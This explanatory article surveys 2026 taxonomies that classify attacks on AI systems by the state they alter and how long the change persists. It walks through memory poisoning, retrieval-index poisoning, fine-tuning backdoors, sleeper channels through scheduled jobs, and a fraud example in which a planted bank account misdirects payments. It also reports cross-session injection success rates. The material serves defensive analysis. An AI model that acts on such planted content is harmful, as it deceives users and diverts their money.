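# Classifying attacks on AI systems by the state they change

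## What does it mean to sort attacks by what they change?

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make the system give wrong answers, disclose private data, take harmful actions or stop working. Researchers and standards bodies have published many taxonomies that group such attacks by technique or by the attacker's goal. These taxonomies often also divide attacks by lifecycle stage, according to whether the attacker acts while developers collect data and train the model or after they have put it into service. Several papers from 2026 instead sort attacks by which part of the system's state they alter and how long the alteration lasts. System state is everything in an AI system that can change and that shapes its later behaviour.

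Interest in state has grown because deployed systems now keep more of it. In *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) trace a shift toward long-term memory in research on agents, which are programs that run a large language model repeatedly and let it use tools such as web search or email. Earlier security work on agents dealt mostly with knowledge held inside the model and with manipulated prompts in a conversation. Long-term memory gives attackers a target that remains after the conversation ends, so an attacker who writes to it need not be present when the harm occurs.

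### How a deployed assistant produces an answer

A company might run an assistant for its staff that is built on a language model. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers inside it. During training, an algorithm adjusts these numbers to reduce the model's error on many examples. Developers usually pre-train a model on a vast body of general text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller dataset suited to a task or field. Once they deploy the model, or put it into live use, its weights normally stay fixed. An employee's question does not change them, and the model by itself carries nothing over from one conversation to the next.

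The assistant can therefore use information about last week's invoices only if it arrives as text. For each answer, software around the model assembles a context, which is all the text the model processes before it replies. The context contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the exchange so far, any email or file the employee has added, and passages from the company's data stores. A session is one continuous exchange, and the software clears the context when the session ends.

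In retrieval, a search component compares the question with a retrieval index, a searchable collection of documents, and copies the best-matching passages into the context. The company can therefore update the assistant by editing a document, without retraining (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Machine Learning*). Anyone else who manages to edit the document can change the assistant in the same way.

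Agents load some stored text without searching for it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested memory attacks on two agents and describes how one of them, HERMES, copies its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whether or not the memory is relevant to the question. The agent loads a skill file, which contains saved instructions for a certain kind of task, when it starts a task of that kind.

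All this text reaches the model through one channel that doesn't reliably separate instructions from data. Vassilev and colleagues liken this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, in which text from a web form runs as a database command. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits the flaw by placing text in the model's input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. The attacker can type that text directly or leave it in an email, web page or document that the assistant will later process.

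Poisoning means planting malicious content in data that a system will later learn from or retrieve. Vassilev and colleagues limit poisoning attacks to the training stage in their glossary, but in their main text they also describe poisoning the knowledge base from which a deployed system retrieves. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in the weights that appears only when a particular trigger, such as a phrase, is present. Some authors use the term more broadly; *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), for example, calls a poisoned memory a "contextual backdoor". The narrower definition separates backdoors in the weights from poisoned memories, which a defender would have to look for in a different place.

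### Weights, persistent stores and ephemeral context

Attacks can change three kinds of state. Weights change through training or direct editing, and every use of the model draws on them. Persistent stores, such as memories, retrieval indexes and skill files, hold data outside the weights that survives a session and later reaches the model. Ephemeral context is the text of the current session, which disappears when the session ends unless something saves it.

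The distinction between weights and stores matters to anyone who has to inspect or repair a system. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu et al., 2026) compares memory outside a model's parameters with memory inside them. An operator can usually read an outside record, trace its origin, revise it and delete it. A specific piece of information is harder to locate inside the model, and correcting it may take further editing or retraining.

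Their division does not exactly match the one between lasting and temporary state, though. Their internal category includes the intermediate results that a model caches while it processes a text, which may disappear when the session ends. Lin and colleagues describe a recommender system that saves such a cache for each user's profile and reuses it across requests. The saved cache behaves like a persistent store, except that nobody can read it as text.

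A store differs from ephemeral context in that it survives past the end of the session, regardless of how much text either holds. A very large context window lets a model draw on more of the current conversation, but, as Lin and colleagues note, the window's contents do not automatically carry over to later conversations. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a scheme for labelling prompt injections, applies a strict version of this test. It counts an injection as modifying an agent's state only if the injection explicitly directs a persistent change meant to affect future behaviour. Influence later in the same session is not enough. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly separates transient attacks, which end with the interaction or session, from persistent ones. That two-way split is simpler, but it puts a changed parameter and a changed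 internal record in the same class, although they need very different repairs.

A single attack can pass through several kinds of state. An email enters the ephemeral context. If the assistant saves a note about it, the content is now in a store, and if the company later trains a model on its saved notes, the content may reach the weights. *PerMIT* (2026), a proposal for securing agent memory, states that "transient exposure can become durable influence". *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) tests this kind of movement between states. A document serves only as the entry point, and the researchers measure whether the agent sends an unwanted email later, after the software has discarded the conversation in which the agent encountered the document. Sorting by state therefore means classifying an attack by where the change ends up, which may not be where the attacker got in.

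### Durability and blast radius

Durability is how long a malicious change keeps its effect if nobody removes it, and how well it survives normal operation, which differs for each kind of state. Sessions end. Memory software merges old entries and drops others, and Lin and colleagues warn that rules favouring recently or frequently used entries may preserve malicious ones. Companies rebuild their indexes, fine-tune their models again and eventually replace them.

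Durability is the whole time during which a change could still do harm. It is easy to confuse with delay, which is the time between when an attacker installs a payload and when it does harm. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) classifies attacks by delay, which is useful because a long delay makes it hard to connect cause and effect. But delay doesn't determine durability, since a change can lie dormant for months and act once, or act within the hour and go on acting for a year.

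Blast radius is the set of users and sessions that a change can affect. It depends mostly on who shares the altered state. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* observes that private local memory limits the scale of an attack, while a shared store or a synchronised profile can expose many agents to the same change. The blast radius is an upper bound on who is actually harmed. For example, a poisoned page can harm only users whose questions cause the search to fetch it.

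How long a change lasts doesn't determine how many people it affects. A false entry in the memory an assistant keeps for one person may last for years and mislead only that person. Malicious text in a group chat with an assistant may be short-lived but affect several users, according to *Thread*, an entry in ATLAS, the public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The entry also notes that a thread can continue over several sessions. In that case the service must be saving the conversation somewhere, so the text is no longer strictly ephemeral.

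### One false sentence in four places

Suppose an attacker wants to misdirect a company's next payment to a supplier by making the company's assistant give a false bank account. At the Black Hat conference in August 2024, Michael Bargury, cofounder of the security company Zenity, showed attacks on Microsoft's workplace assistant Copilot. Fortune (2024) reported that they relied on Copilot's ordinary function of fetching data from a user's own workspace. Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* describes a related case study in which an employee asks Copilot for a vendor's bank details. The reply contains the attacker's details and cites a legitimate-looking file, and the employee transfers the money.

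In the simplest version of the example, the false sentence is in an email that the assistant reads once. An employee asks the assistant to summarize the email and then, in the same session, asks for the supplier's account number. If nothing saves the sentence, only this employee is at risk, and only until the session ends.

That proviso and the words "reads once" both matter. In one of Bargury's demonstrations, according to Futurism, a malicious email changed the recipient of a bank transfer without the employee having to open it. Presumably the assistant found the message by searching the mailbox. A mailbox that an assistant searches is a small retrieval index, so closing the session would not have helped while the email was still there.

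The sentence could instead be stored in the employee's saved memory. Many assistants keep a database of facts and preferences for each user, and MITRE's *Memory*, another ATLAS entry, notes that an attacker can add to it through prompt injection. Only that employee is at risk, as before, but now in every later session in which that memory reaches the context. Starting a new conversation doesn't remove the entry, so someone has to delete it or the memory software has to drop it during routine cleanup. With an agent built like HERMES, which takes a frozen copy of the memory when a session starts, a deletion would presumably take effect only from the next session.

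An attack that changes a wiki page in the shared retrieval index can affect more people. Every employee with access to the page is at risk whenever a question about the supplier leads the search to it, and so is any automated process that looks up payment details through the same index. The effect ends once someone corrects the page and the index is updated, except in sessions that have already fetched the old passage, which keep their copy until they close. Employees who check their own saved memory will find nothing wrong.

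Finally, the attacker may get the sentence into the data that the company uses to fine-tune its model. This version is less certain to work than the others, because training adjusts the model's weights slightly instead of storing the sentence word for word, and one line among thousands of examples may have no reliable effect. If the model does learn the false number, everyone who uses it is at risk, in any application the company has built on it, even with an empty memory and retrieval switched off. An attacker who trains in a backdoor could limit the effect to prompts that contain a trigger, such as the supplier's name.

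Deleting the record from the training data does not change a model that has already learned from it. The company has to go back to an earlier version of the model, retrain without the record, or try an approximate method for removing the record's influence from the weights.

*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) describes a trade-off that applies to the example. Where untrusted content can enter persistent memory directly, one injection during ordinary use can affect later sessions. Changing the weights is harder for the attacker because the content has to pass through a separate update process, but content that gets through may have wider effects and be harder to unlearn. This is an argument about how such systems are built, and a company that fine-tunes on unreviewed chat logs would have removed most of the obstacle.

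### Stage against state

A lifecycle scheme groups the email, the memory entry and the wiki page together, because the attacker plants each of them after deployment and each works by putting text into the context of a finished model. In a taxonomy published by NIST, the American standards institute, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative systems first by what the attacker seeks to compromise, but they also describe the split between attacks on training and attacks on the deployed model as one major division. By that split, only the fine-tuning record counts as an attack on training.

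A state-based scheme separates these attacks into three classes. The email changes the ephemeral context, the memory entry and the wiki page change persistent stores, and the fine-tuning record changes the weights. But the kind of state alone does not distinguish one employee's memory from a page that the whole company relies on. A defender also needs to know which store the attacker changed and who uses it, so blast radius has to accompany the label.

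Chu argues for sorting attacks by the component they affect. He says that labels such as "injection" or "poisoning" cover attacks that need different defences in different parts of a system, so a designer cannot tell from the label where to put the controls. Chu is criticising classification by type of attack, but the same problem applies to a class as broad as "deployment attack", which covers both the email and the wiki page even though closing a session deals only with the email.

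The stage of an attack indicates what access the attacker needed, whether to a training set or only to someone's inbox, and where a check could have stopped the attack. Defenders also know the stage before they know what state the attack will change. A filter on incoming mail, for example, has to act before anyone can tell whether a message will disappear when the session ends, be stored in memory or end up in future training data. It is disputed whether the stage or the changed state is more useful for deciding what to guard, where to look for damage and how to undo it.

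## Why do most taxonomies sort by lifecycle stage, and which attacks do not fit?

Sorting by lifecycle stage suits a machine-learning system with only one part worth changing, the model. A spam filter or image classifier learns from examples and then applies what it has learned to new inputs. If nobody retrains it, the timing of an attack determines what the attack can change. An attacker who interferes with training changes the model, while a later attacker can change only the input that the model is processing. The older division into causative attacks, which influence what a model learns, and exploratory attacks, which probe or exploit a trained model, also separates attacks on training from later ones. In a draft that preceded its current taxonomy, NIST (2019) likewise assigned the security problems specific to machine learning to two phases, training and inference (running the trained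 model on new input).

Stage is rarely the only criterion, however. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) lists the most common ways of classifying attacks on machine-learning models. These include lifecycle stage, the attacker's purpose, target, knowledge and strategy, the security property at risk, and the kind of data and control involved. NIST's current taxonomy, AI 100-2e2025 (March 2025), records the stage but does not put it first.

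### Stage in the NIST taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack along five dimensions: the type of AI system, the lifecycle stage at which the attack occurs, the attacker's goals, their capabilities and access, and their knowledge of the system. The system is either predictive, like a classifier that labels its inputs, or generative, like a model that writes text. The attacker's goal may be to make the system unavailable, make it give wrong output, extract private information or, with generative systems, get around restrictions on their use.

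Lifecycle taxonomies classify an attack by when the attacker acts, which may be long before the attack has any effect. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge this gap for availability attacks, which can start at training or deployment but usually have their impact at deployment.

For predictive systems, Vassilev and colleagues recognise two stages, training and deployment. During training, an attacker may control some of the data or its labels, the model's parameters, or the learning algorithm's code, and all of these lead to some form of poisoning. During deployment, the attacker can mislead the model with altered inputs or query it to infer private information. Backdoor attacks span both stages, because the attacker usually plants examples containing a trigger in the training data and later puts the same trigger into an input. Vassilev and colleagues call backdoors the only attacks in the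 literature that need control of both training and testing data, and they classify them as poisoning.

For generative systems, the training stage covers pre-training and fine-tuning. They describe the deployment stage at greater length and trace its weaknesses to common ways of building applications, such as putting instructions in the context, fetching outside data at runtime, passing the model's output to other software, and running the model as an agent. They also define a capability called resource control, the attacker's ability to modify documents or web pages that the model will process at runtime.

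The taxonomy therefore places poisoned retrieval data far from poisoned training data. It lists "knowledge base poisoning" as a technique for indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants the text instead of typing it to the model. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which researchers made a retrieval system give chosen answers to particular questions, and other work in which a single poisoned document served several attack goals. The placement follows from access, since knowledge base poisoning and indirect prompt injection both require resource control. It fits the usual meaning of prompt injection less well, because a wiki page that gives a false bank account number need not contain any instruction, and an assistant that repeats the number is doing what its developers built it to do.

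Agent memory gets much less attention. The section on agents mentions it once, as a feature of some agents. Its main argument is that agents inherit the weaknesses of the generative models inside them and that access to tools makes the consequences worse. Vassilev and colleagues say security research on agents is still in its early stages. The index of attacks has numbered entries for data, backdoor, targeted and model poisoning, but none for memory poisoning or knowledge base poisoning. A reader has to know to look for the latter under indirect prompt injection.

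NIST does not appear to have filled these gaps in a later edition. Vassilev (2025), in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, slides for a spring 2025 forum, described the taxonomy as "maintained annually" and left the last digit of the next edition's year open. NIST's web page for the work by Vassilev and colleagues lists changes to author affiliations and figure descriptions in April 2025 and an index error found that June, but no newer edition. The OECD's catalogue of AI policies still has the March 2025 version in an entry updated in May 2026.

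NIST also addresses agents in *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, with comments due in March 2026. It distinguishes the risks of a model encountering adversarial data, as in indirect prompt injection, from the risks of using an insecure model, such as a poisoned one. It also includes risks that need no attacker. A poisoned memory would presumably count as adversarial data, in the same group as an email that the agent reads once. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST also plans guidance on responding to AI incidents, which would cover those involving data, models, autonomous agents, supporting infrastructure and the supply chain. These categories are mostly parts of a system, not stages of its lifecycle.

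### The complaint about overlap

*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, objects that NIST's categories overlap. NIST's index gives indirect prompt injection and "misaligned outputs" separate numbers, although the guide says both entries describe the same attacks in terms of different goals. The index also lists model poisoning under three numbers. The guide says such overlaps can make the taxonomy less useful to practitioners.

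Vassilev and colleagues deliberately list some classes of attack several times, because an attacker can use one technique for different goals, and a company worried about leaks may well want a different list from a company worried about outages. That answers most of the objection to the repetition, but giving model poisoning three numbers is harder to defend, because data poisoning keeps a single number wherever it appears. The repetition comes from sorting by goal and by type of system, so it would remain if NIST dropped the stage dimension.

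Kiribuchi and colleagues also say that the *AI Quality Management Guideline*, which goes through the lifecycle step by step, spreads its explanation of each attack across many subsections, so readers may struggle to understand any one attack as a whole. Their own guide sorts attacks into eleven types by technical method. This is easier to read, but it does not separate lasting changes from temporary ones. Their mapping to MITRE's ATLAS catalogue puts both poisoning a retrieval index and extracting a system prompt under prompt injection. The index stays poisoned after the session, but extracting a prompt changes nothing in the system.

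NIST added the index to its taxonomy in the 2025 edition so that people could refer precisely to individual attacks and mitigations, and Vassilev expects companies to build compliance-checking products on it. NIST presents the taxonomy as a starting point and does not claim that it is exhaustive. Classifying an attack on all five dimensions also shows more than its stage, since resource control distinguishes a planted document from a prompt that the attacker typed.

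### Schemes with more stages

A two-stage scheme puts everything that happens after training into one class. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023), a survey of defences for image classifiers, divides the lifecycle into five stages: pre-training, training, post-training, deployment and inference. Pre-training here means preparing the data and the model's architecture before training begins. The survey associates backdoor attacks with training, weight attacks with deployment, and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause an error, with inference.

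The distinction between deployment and inference matters most for sorting by state. At the deployment stage, the defender has a finished model installed on a device or platform, where an attacker may alter its weights. At the inference stage, the defender controls only the incoming samples. Both kinds of attack could happen on the same day, so the boundary between the stages depends less on time than on what the attacker changes.

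Wu and colleagues sort defences rather than attacks by lifecycle stage, and their survey shows that a defence need not act at the same stage as the attack. It lists defences against backdoors at four of the five stages. Even if the attacker acted during training, a developer can look for poisoned examples before training, use a training procedure that resists them, test or repair the finished model, or reject inputs that seem to contain a trigger.

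Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, use eight stages, which cover the software around the model as well as the model itself:

- data collection
- pretraining
- post-training alignment, the further training that shapes how a model follows instructions and what it refuses
- packaging and supply chain
- retrieval and memory
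- prompting and inference
- tool and agent execution
- deployment and maintenance

Unlike the NIST taxonomy, this list gives retrieval and memory a place of their own. The list is only partly chronological, since it puts deployment last even though fetching documents, answering prompts and calling tools all happen while a system is in service. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang say that their stages are security boundaries as well as a chronology, and "boundary" better describes the second half of the list, where the entries are parts of a running system.

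Like Chu, they think the name of an attack is not specific enough. "Poisoning" may refer to pretraining data, alignment data, a retrieval collection, a tool's description, a memory, an evaluation benchmark or a monitoring log. "Prompt injection" is similarly ambiguous, since the text may come directly from a user, from a retrieved document, from a stored memory or from a tool's output. For privacy, they go further and require an evaluator to specify where the data is, because leaks from weights, context windows, retrieval stores and memories need different remedies. They make this argument about information leaving a system, but it applies equally well to malicious content entering one. The argument is about state, even though their survey is organized by lifecycle stage.

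### The case for sorting by stage

The best argument for labeling attacks by stage is that the stage reflects the attacker's access. Someone who can only send prompts to a finished assistant has very different access from someone who can add examples to its training set or tamper with a software package it depends on. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe seven kinds of attacker, including these, and most belong naturally to one part of the lifecycle. Defenders who know the stage can rule out many suspects and methods.

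The lifecycle stage of an attack also indicates who is responsible. Vassilev and colleagues observe that with generative AI, more than with predictive AI, different organisations often collect the data, train the model, host it and build applications on it. A company that rents a model cannot inspect the pre-training data, though it can control who edits its retrieval index. If it learns that an attack came in through pre-training, it knows to contact its supplier. A description of the changed weights would not by itself identify which supplier let the change in.

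Some checks work only at one point in the process. A dataset publisher can release cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from each file's contents, so that a developer who downloads the data can confirm that nobody has replaced a file since. Vassilev and colleagues recommend this against attackers who take over web domains on a dataset's list of sources. The developer has to check before training, because the damage is much harder to see afterwards. Vassilev calls it "meaningless" to scan a model's weights, since nobody can tell from the numbers alone how the model will behave. Wu and colleagues review several ways of testing a finished model for backdoors, so Vassilev's claim is too strong if it means that nobody can examine one.

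These are good reasons to record the stage, but not all of them require making it a main division. If the reason is access, the NIST taxonomy already records that separately under capabilities. Stage is then a convenient summary of access, and it works well as long as each kind of access belongs to one stage. It works less well when an attacker can write to a store or reach the weights after deployment, or when a deployed system supplies data for further training.

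### Four hard cases

The first case is the false account number that an assistant copies from an email into the memory it keeps for an employee. The label "deployment attack" is correct, but it also covers an email that the assistant never saves. The other NIST dimensions do not separate the two emails either. Both attack a generative system, aim at wrong output and depend on resource control, and the attacker may know the same amount in each case. Two attacks can therefore match on all five dimensions even though one ends with the session and the other does not.

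Unlike a two-stage scheme, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's eight-stage scheme can distinguish the two emails, because only one of them involves the retrieval and memory stage. But its label for the saved entry is somewhat ambiguous. They list contamination of memory across users under retrieval and memory, but "persistent state corruption" under tool and agent execution, so an agent that writes to its own memory through a tool could belong to either. They may not see this as a problem, because they expect real attacks to combine several techniques and do not treat attack names as mutually exclusive.

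A document that enters the retrieval index after release is also a deployment attack. The label is correct, but it says little about how the attack works. Suppose the attacker edits the supplier's wiki page a week before the company launches the assistant, while staff are still building the index. The model finished training months earlier at another firm, and no employee has used the assistant yet, so the edit does not clearly belong to either training or deployment. Once the assistant is running, the page misleads employees in the same way whether it was edited before or after launch, although a review before launch could have caught only the earlier edit. The deployment label is therefore uninformative for a document indexed after release, and also ambiguous for one indexed just before.

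Altering a model's weights on a serving machine causes a more serious problem for sorting by lifecycle stage. An attacker with the right access can change some of the weights while the model is in use, for instance by inducing errors in the machine's memory chips. In the terms of Vassilev and colleagues, this attacker has model control. They define an attack that works through model control as model poisoning, which their glossary confines to training. This attack involves no training, so the name implies the wrong stage, and an investigator who relied on it would search the training records for an event that took place on a server.

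The investigator could ignore the glossary and accurately call it a deployment attack, but Vassilev and colleagues assume that in such attacks the model is already trained and the attacker works through inputs and queries. Their NIST taxonomy mentions Rowhammer, a way of disturbing memory chips, only as a means of inferring secrets. Kiribuchi and colleagues make Rowhammer one of their eleven attack types, and the closest NIST entry they found was model extraction, in which an attacker copies information about a model but leaves it unchanged.

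NIST's scheme is partly defensible because Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies, and tampering with a server may count as such an attack. Other lifecycle schemes can handle weight attacks. Wu and colleagues, for example, put them at deployment, where they happen. Stage labels misplace these attacks only if a scheme assumes that weights can change solely during training.

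The last case is user data that later enters training. Kiribuchi and colleagues assume that the operators of a typical AI system fine-tune it continuously or periodically on data from its use. A customer could send misleading messages to such a system, and the company could train on the chat logs months later. The attacker would have acted during the deployment of one version, but the change would take hold during the training of the next. NIST's stage dimension is based on when the attacker mounts the attack, which suggests deployment, but NIST's definition of poisoning suggests training. More careful dating would not resolve this ambiguity, because both dates are correct.

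The rest of the taxonomy suggests how Vassilev and colleagues would classify the customer's messages. An attacker who buys a web domain and fills it with false content may do so before any training run has begun, yet they classify this as data poisoning at the training stage. By that convention, the customer's messages are a training attack on the next version of the model. But the same messages might also act as a prompt injection in the session in which the customer sends them, so the same text would have two labels, depending on which effect the analyst is considering. An analyst could resolve this by recording separately when the attacker acted and which state the attack changed.

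## Which taxonomies sort by state or persistence, and what do they leave out?

Four papers from April to July 2026 classify attacks on AI agents by where a malicious change sits, how it gets from one session to another, or how long it waits before doing harm. They define lasting state differently. Only one covers changes to a model's weights, and none records how long a change would last if nobody removed it.

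### The delay between planting and harm

The Layered Attack Surface Model, which Chu proposed in April 2026, divides an agent into seven layers:

- Foundation: the trained weights
- Cognitive: the model's reasoning and plans while it works on a task
- Memory: saved memories and retrieval
- Tool execution: what tools return to the agent, and what the agent does with them
- Coordination: messages between agents
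- Ecosystem: components that someone installs before the agent runs, such as tool servers, software packages and downloaded models
- Governance: the logs and other records that people use to hold a system to account

Chu puts two parts of an agent in different layers if a check on one cannot detect an attack on the other without extra instruments, and if the two need different controls. Three of the layers roughly match the three kinds of state: the foundation layer matches weights, the memory layer matches persistent stores, and the cognitive layer matches ephemeral context. But Chu's account of memory also includes the active conversation and "procedural memory", some of which is stored in fine-tuned weights. Weights also appear in the ecosystem layer, as downloaded model files.

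The model's other axis is time. Chu defines four classes by the gap between planting something malicious and the harm it causes:

- T1: planting and harm happen in the same call to the model.
- T2: the harm comes later in the same session.
- T3: the agent writes the malicious content to persistent memory in one session, and the harm comes in a later one.
- T4: session boundaries do not limit the gap. Either the agent's behaviour drifts without any planted item (T4a), or a payload waits in the weights or another supplied component until a trigger appears (T4b).

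These classes measure delay rather than durability, but two of them also depend on state. Under Chu's coding rules, an attack belongs in T3 only if it involves a write to memory, and a dormant payload belongs in T4 only if it sits in weights or training data. Because T3 requires a memory write, it can't be fully independent of the memory layer, although Chu calls the time axis orthogonal to the layers.

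The coding rules for T3 and T4 don't cover some attacks that persist outside memory and the weights. For example, an attacker might trick an agent into scheduling a job to run three weeks later. The job crosses many session boundaries, but the rules exclude it because it needs no memory entry or change to the weights. Chu's broader general definition of T4 would include the job, because it covers any delay that ends with an arbitrary trigger. Under that definition, a memory entry that takes effect only when a certain word appears would belong in both T3 and T4.

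### What the count of 116 papers supports

Chu searched four databases for work from January 2021 to April 2026 and, after screening, kept 116 of the 1,634 records. He placed each paper in one or more of 28 cells, one for each combination of seven layers and four time classes, for a total of 144 assignments. Only nine of these (6.3%) are in cells that combine the top three layers (coordination, ecosystem and governance) with the two slowest time classes. Chu says these cells contain the most severe threats, and concludes that more severe threats receive less research.

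The top three layers account for 38 of the 144 assignments, and the two slow classes account for 39. If layer and delay were unrelated, about ten assignments would fall in both groups (38 × 39 ÷ 144, or 7.1% of the total). By this count, researchers have paid little attention to the upper layers or to slow attacks, but they have not especially neglected the combination.

Chu asserts how severe attacks are but gives no severity scale and scores no attack. His examples of severe threats in the zone are covert collusion between agents, agents that act on the wrong goals, and corruption of long-term memory. The last belongs to his memory layer and so lies outside the zone. He may still be right that slow attacks do the most damage, since they have the longest to work before anyone notices. But the survey can't establish a correlation, because it measures only one of the two quantities.

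Chu coded all the papers himself, with no second coder to check agreement. He tested how much the result depends on his choices. Recoding the eight least certain papers changed the zone's count by at most two, and dropping or moving papers left its share between 4.8% and 8.3%. He acknowledges that these tests cannot reveal a systematic bias in how he read the papers.

One of Chu's worked examples shows how much judgement the coding required. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared. Chu assigns the paper to four cells. One is in T3, although he notes that the attack involves no memory write, which his own rule requires. Another is in governance, although he says the paper discusses governance but does not contribute to it. The governance assignment falls in the zone that Chu finds neglected, as does a similar one for an older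 theoretical paper. Removing both would reduce the zone's assignments from nine to seven and strengthen his finding.

His rules for admitting papers probably have the same effect. He admitted 26 recent preprints with too few citations to qualify otherwise, on the grounds that they addressed little-studied areas. The search excluded most conference talks, vendor advisories and red-team reports, where practitioners describe many attacks on deployed systems. It also excluded hardware security and work on language models without agents. The 32 assignments at the foundation layer are therefore weak evidence of how much research exists on attacks that change weights.

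Chu also counts published defences in the survey and finds none for seven cells. He says that three of those cells contain documented attacks, but three is too low on his own evidence. One of the seven is dormant payloads at the foundation layer, and he names two backdoor papers that he placed there.

### Where the change sits when it takes effect

A different approach records where an attack finally acts from. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) studies always-on agents, which run continuously under their owner's identity and combine messaging, memory, skills, scheduling and command-line access. In what the paper calls a sleeper channel, untrusted content enters through one route, stays in the system, and takes effect later with no attacker present.

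One axis of their grid lists five places where the content can persist: the current session's context, long-term memory, a skill the agent wrote for itself, a file, and a scheduled job or other external trigger. The other axis describes the separation between entry and effect. The effect may occur in the same session, in a later session through the same channel, or through a different channel. It may also reach the owner's contacts or occur in a program other than the agent.

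Maloyan and Namiot find prior work on two of the 25 combinations in their grid and illustrate four more with scenarios. They treat 14 as out of scope and five as empty by definition, and they do not claim that the grid is exhaustive. Four of the empty cells are for attacks that act from memory, a skill, a file or a schedule within the session in which they entered. These cells are empty more by convention than by necessity, since an agent could save a note and search for it ten minutes later in the same conversation. The labels for separation are also not mutually exclusive. An attack can enter by email, act through a chat channel and reach the owner's contacts, but the grid gives each attack only one label.

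In Maloyan and Namiot's main scenario, an attacker emails a tip about a "daily health check" that includes a web address the attacker controls. The agent saves a summary of the email in memory. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check, and it creates a scheduled job that contacts that address. The attacker's content has passed through the context, memory and the scheduler, but Maloyan and Namiot classify the attack by the scheduler because their label records only where the attack executes.

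They traced this scenario through the source code of one version of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and marked which conditions they had confirmed in the code. Their sketches of other attacks still depend on unconfirmed steps, such as whether a model would act on a poisoned note. They ran no attacks apart from a few small trials, and they have preregistered a measurement of attack success for later work. Their position paper supports the claim that the route exists in that version of OpenClaw, but it doesn't show how often an attacker who tried it would succeed.

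*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that run on a user's own machine and keep their memory, instructions and configuration in files. It defines a self-state attack as an attacker-induced operation on those files that uses the agent's legitimate permissions. Because the agent has to update some of these files in normal use, a harmful edit can look like routine work.

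They sort the attacks along four axes:

- Target: instructions, memory or configuration
- Mechanism: modifying content, adding it, deleting it, or denying access to it
- Size: a whole file, tens to hundreds of bytes, about a line, or at most four bytes
- Timing: a single write, writes during busy periods, writes during quiet periods, or many small writes over a long time

Denying access means changing a file's permissions so the agent can't read it. The content stays intact, but an agent that treats an unreadable file as missing may continue without its rules. The smallest size class matters just as much, since changing one digit of a saved account number can misdirect a payment.

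Chen and colleagues label their timing patterns T1 to T4, but these labels are unrelated to Chu's. A slow series of writes, for example, describes how the attacker schedules the edits, not how long the harm is delayed or how long the edits last. The catalogue they used to test operating-system defences contains 23 combinations of target, mechanism and size, all with a single write, so the experiment did not cover the other three timing patterns.

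Some of the categories would need further rules before two people could apply them the same way. For example, assumptions about the user count as instructions and other retained information counts as memory, but a saved note that an employee "pays this supplier into account X" could be either. A 60-character sentence could likewise be classed as about a line or as tens of bytes.

Chen and colleagues match each target to an entry in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue: attacks on memory to *AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory* (AML.T0080.000), attacks on instructions to the broader *AI Agent Context Poisoning* (AML.T0080), and attacks on configuration to *Modify AI Agent Configuration* (AML.T0081). ATLAS therefore distinguishes some attacks on agents by what the attacker alters. Its term "context poisoning" is less helpful, because it includes poisoned memory, which outlasts the session it came from. ATLAS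 also does not describe the kind of file operation, so Chen and colleagues turned to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems, which has entries for deleting files and changing permissions. They added the refinements of size and timing themselves.

### The route from one session to the next

*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines cross-session stored prompt injection by the attack's whole path. An attacker introduces content in one session, some of its influence survives in persistent state, a later session loads it, and it changes what the agent does. The stored version can be a summary of the original words, as long as it preserves the harmful influence. The paper compares this to stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker saves malicious code on a website and the code runs when another visitor opens the page.

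Their notation makes the conditions precise. At each step, the software builds the model's context as

C = A(I, H, p, q)

where I is the developer's instructions, H the history of the current session, q the current input, and p whatever part of the persistent state P the system loads at that step. A is the procedure that assembles them. Malicious content can sit in P indefinitely and do nothing, because the model sees only p. An attack counts as cross-session only if content from one session enters P, appears in p during a later session, and alters behaviour there.

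Xie and colleagues describe each attack by its source, the channel in which it persists, the mechanism that brings it back into the context, and its objective. The channels are agent memory, files, and data that connected tools keep. Content may return because the system always loads it, a search retrieves it, or the agent opens a file or calls a tool. The attacker may want to change the facts available to the agent, the agent's preferences, or its actions.

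The researchers built a benchmark of 486 cases around an agent similar to OpenClaw, doing simulated work in online retail, travel and finance. In each case, the agent first received an adversarial request and could write to one of the three channels. They then ended the session, deleted the conversation and opened a new session with an ordinary request, leaving only the stored state. They ran each case three times on each of five language models. A language model judged some outcomes, and human checkers agreed with it in over 98% of a sample.

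Averaged over models and domains, the attack achieved its objective in 41.9% of attempts. The agent stored the malicious content in 77.4% of attempts. Later sessions loaded stored content in 86.3% of cases, and loaded content achieved the attacker's objective in 64.6%. (The three averages multiply to slightly more than 41.9% because the rates differ between models.)

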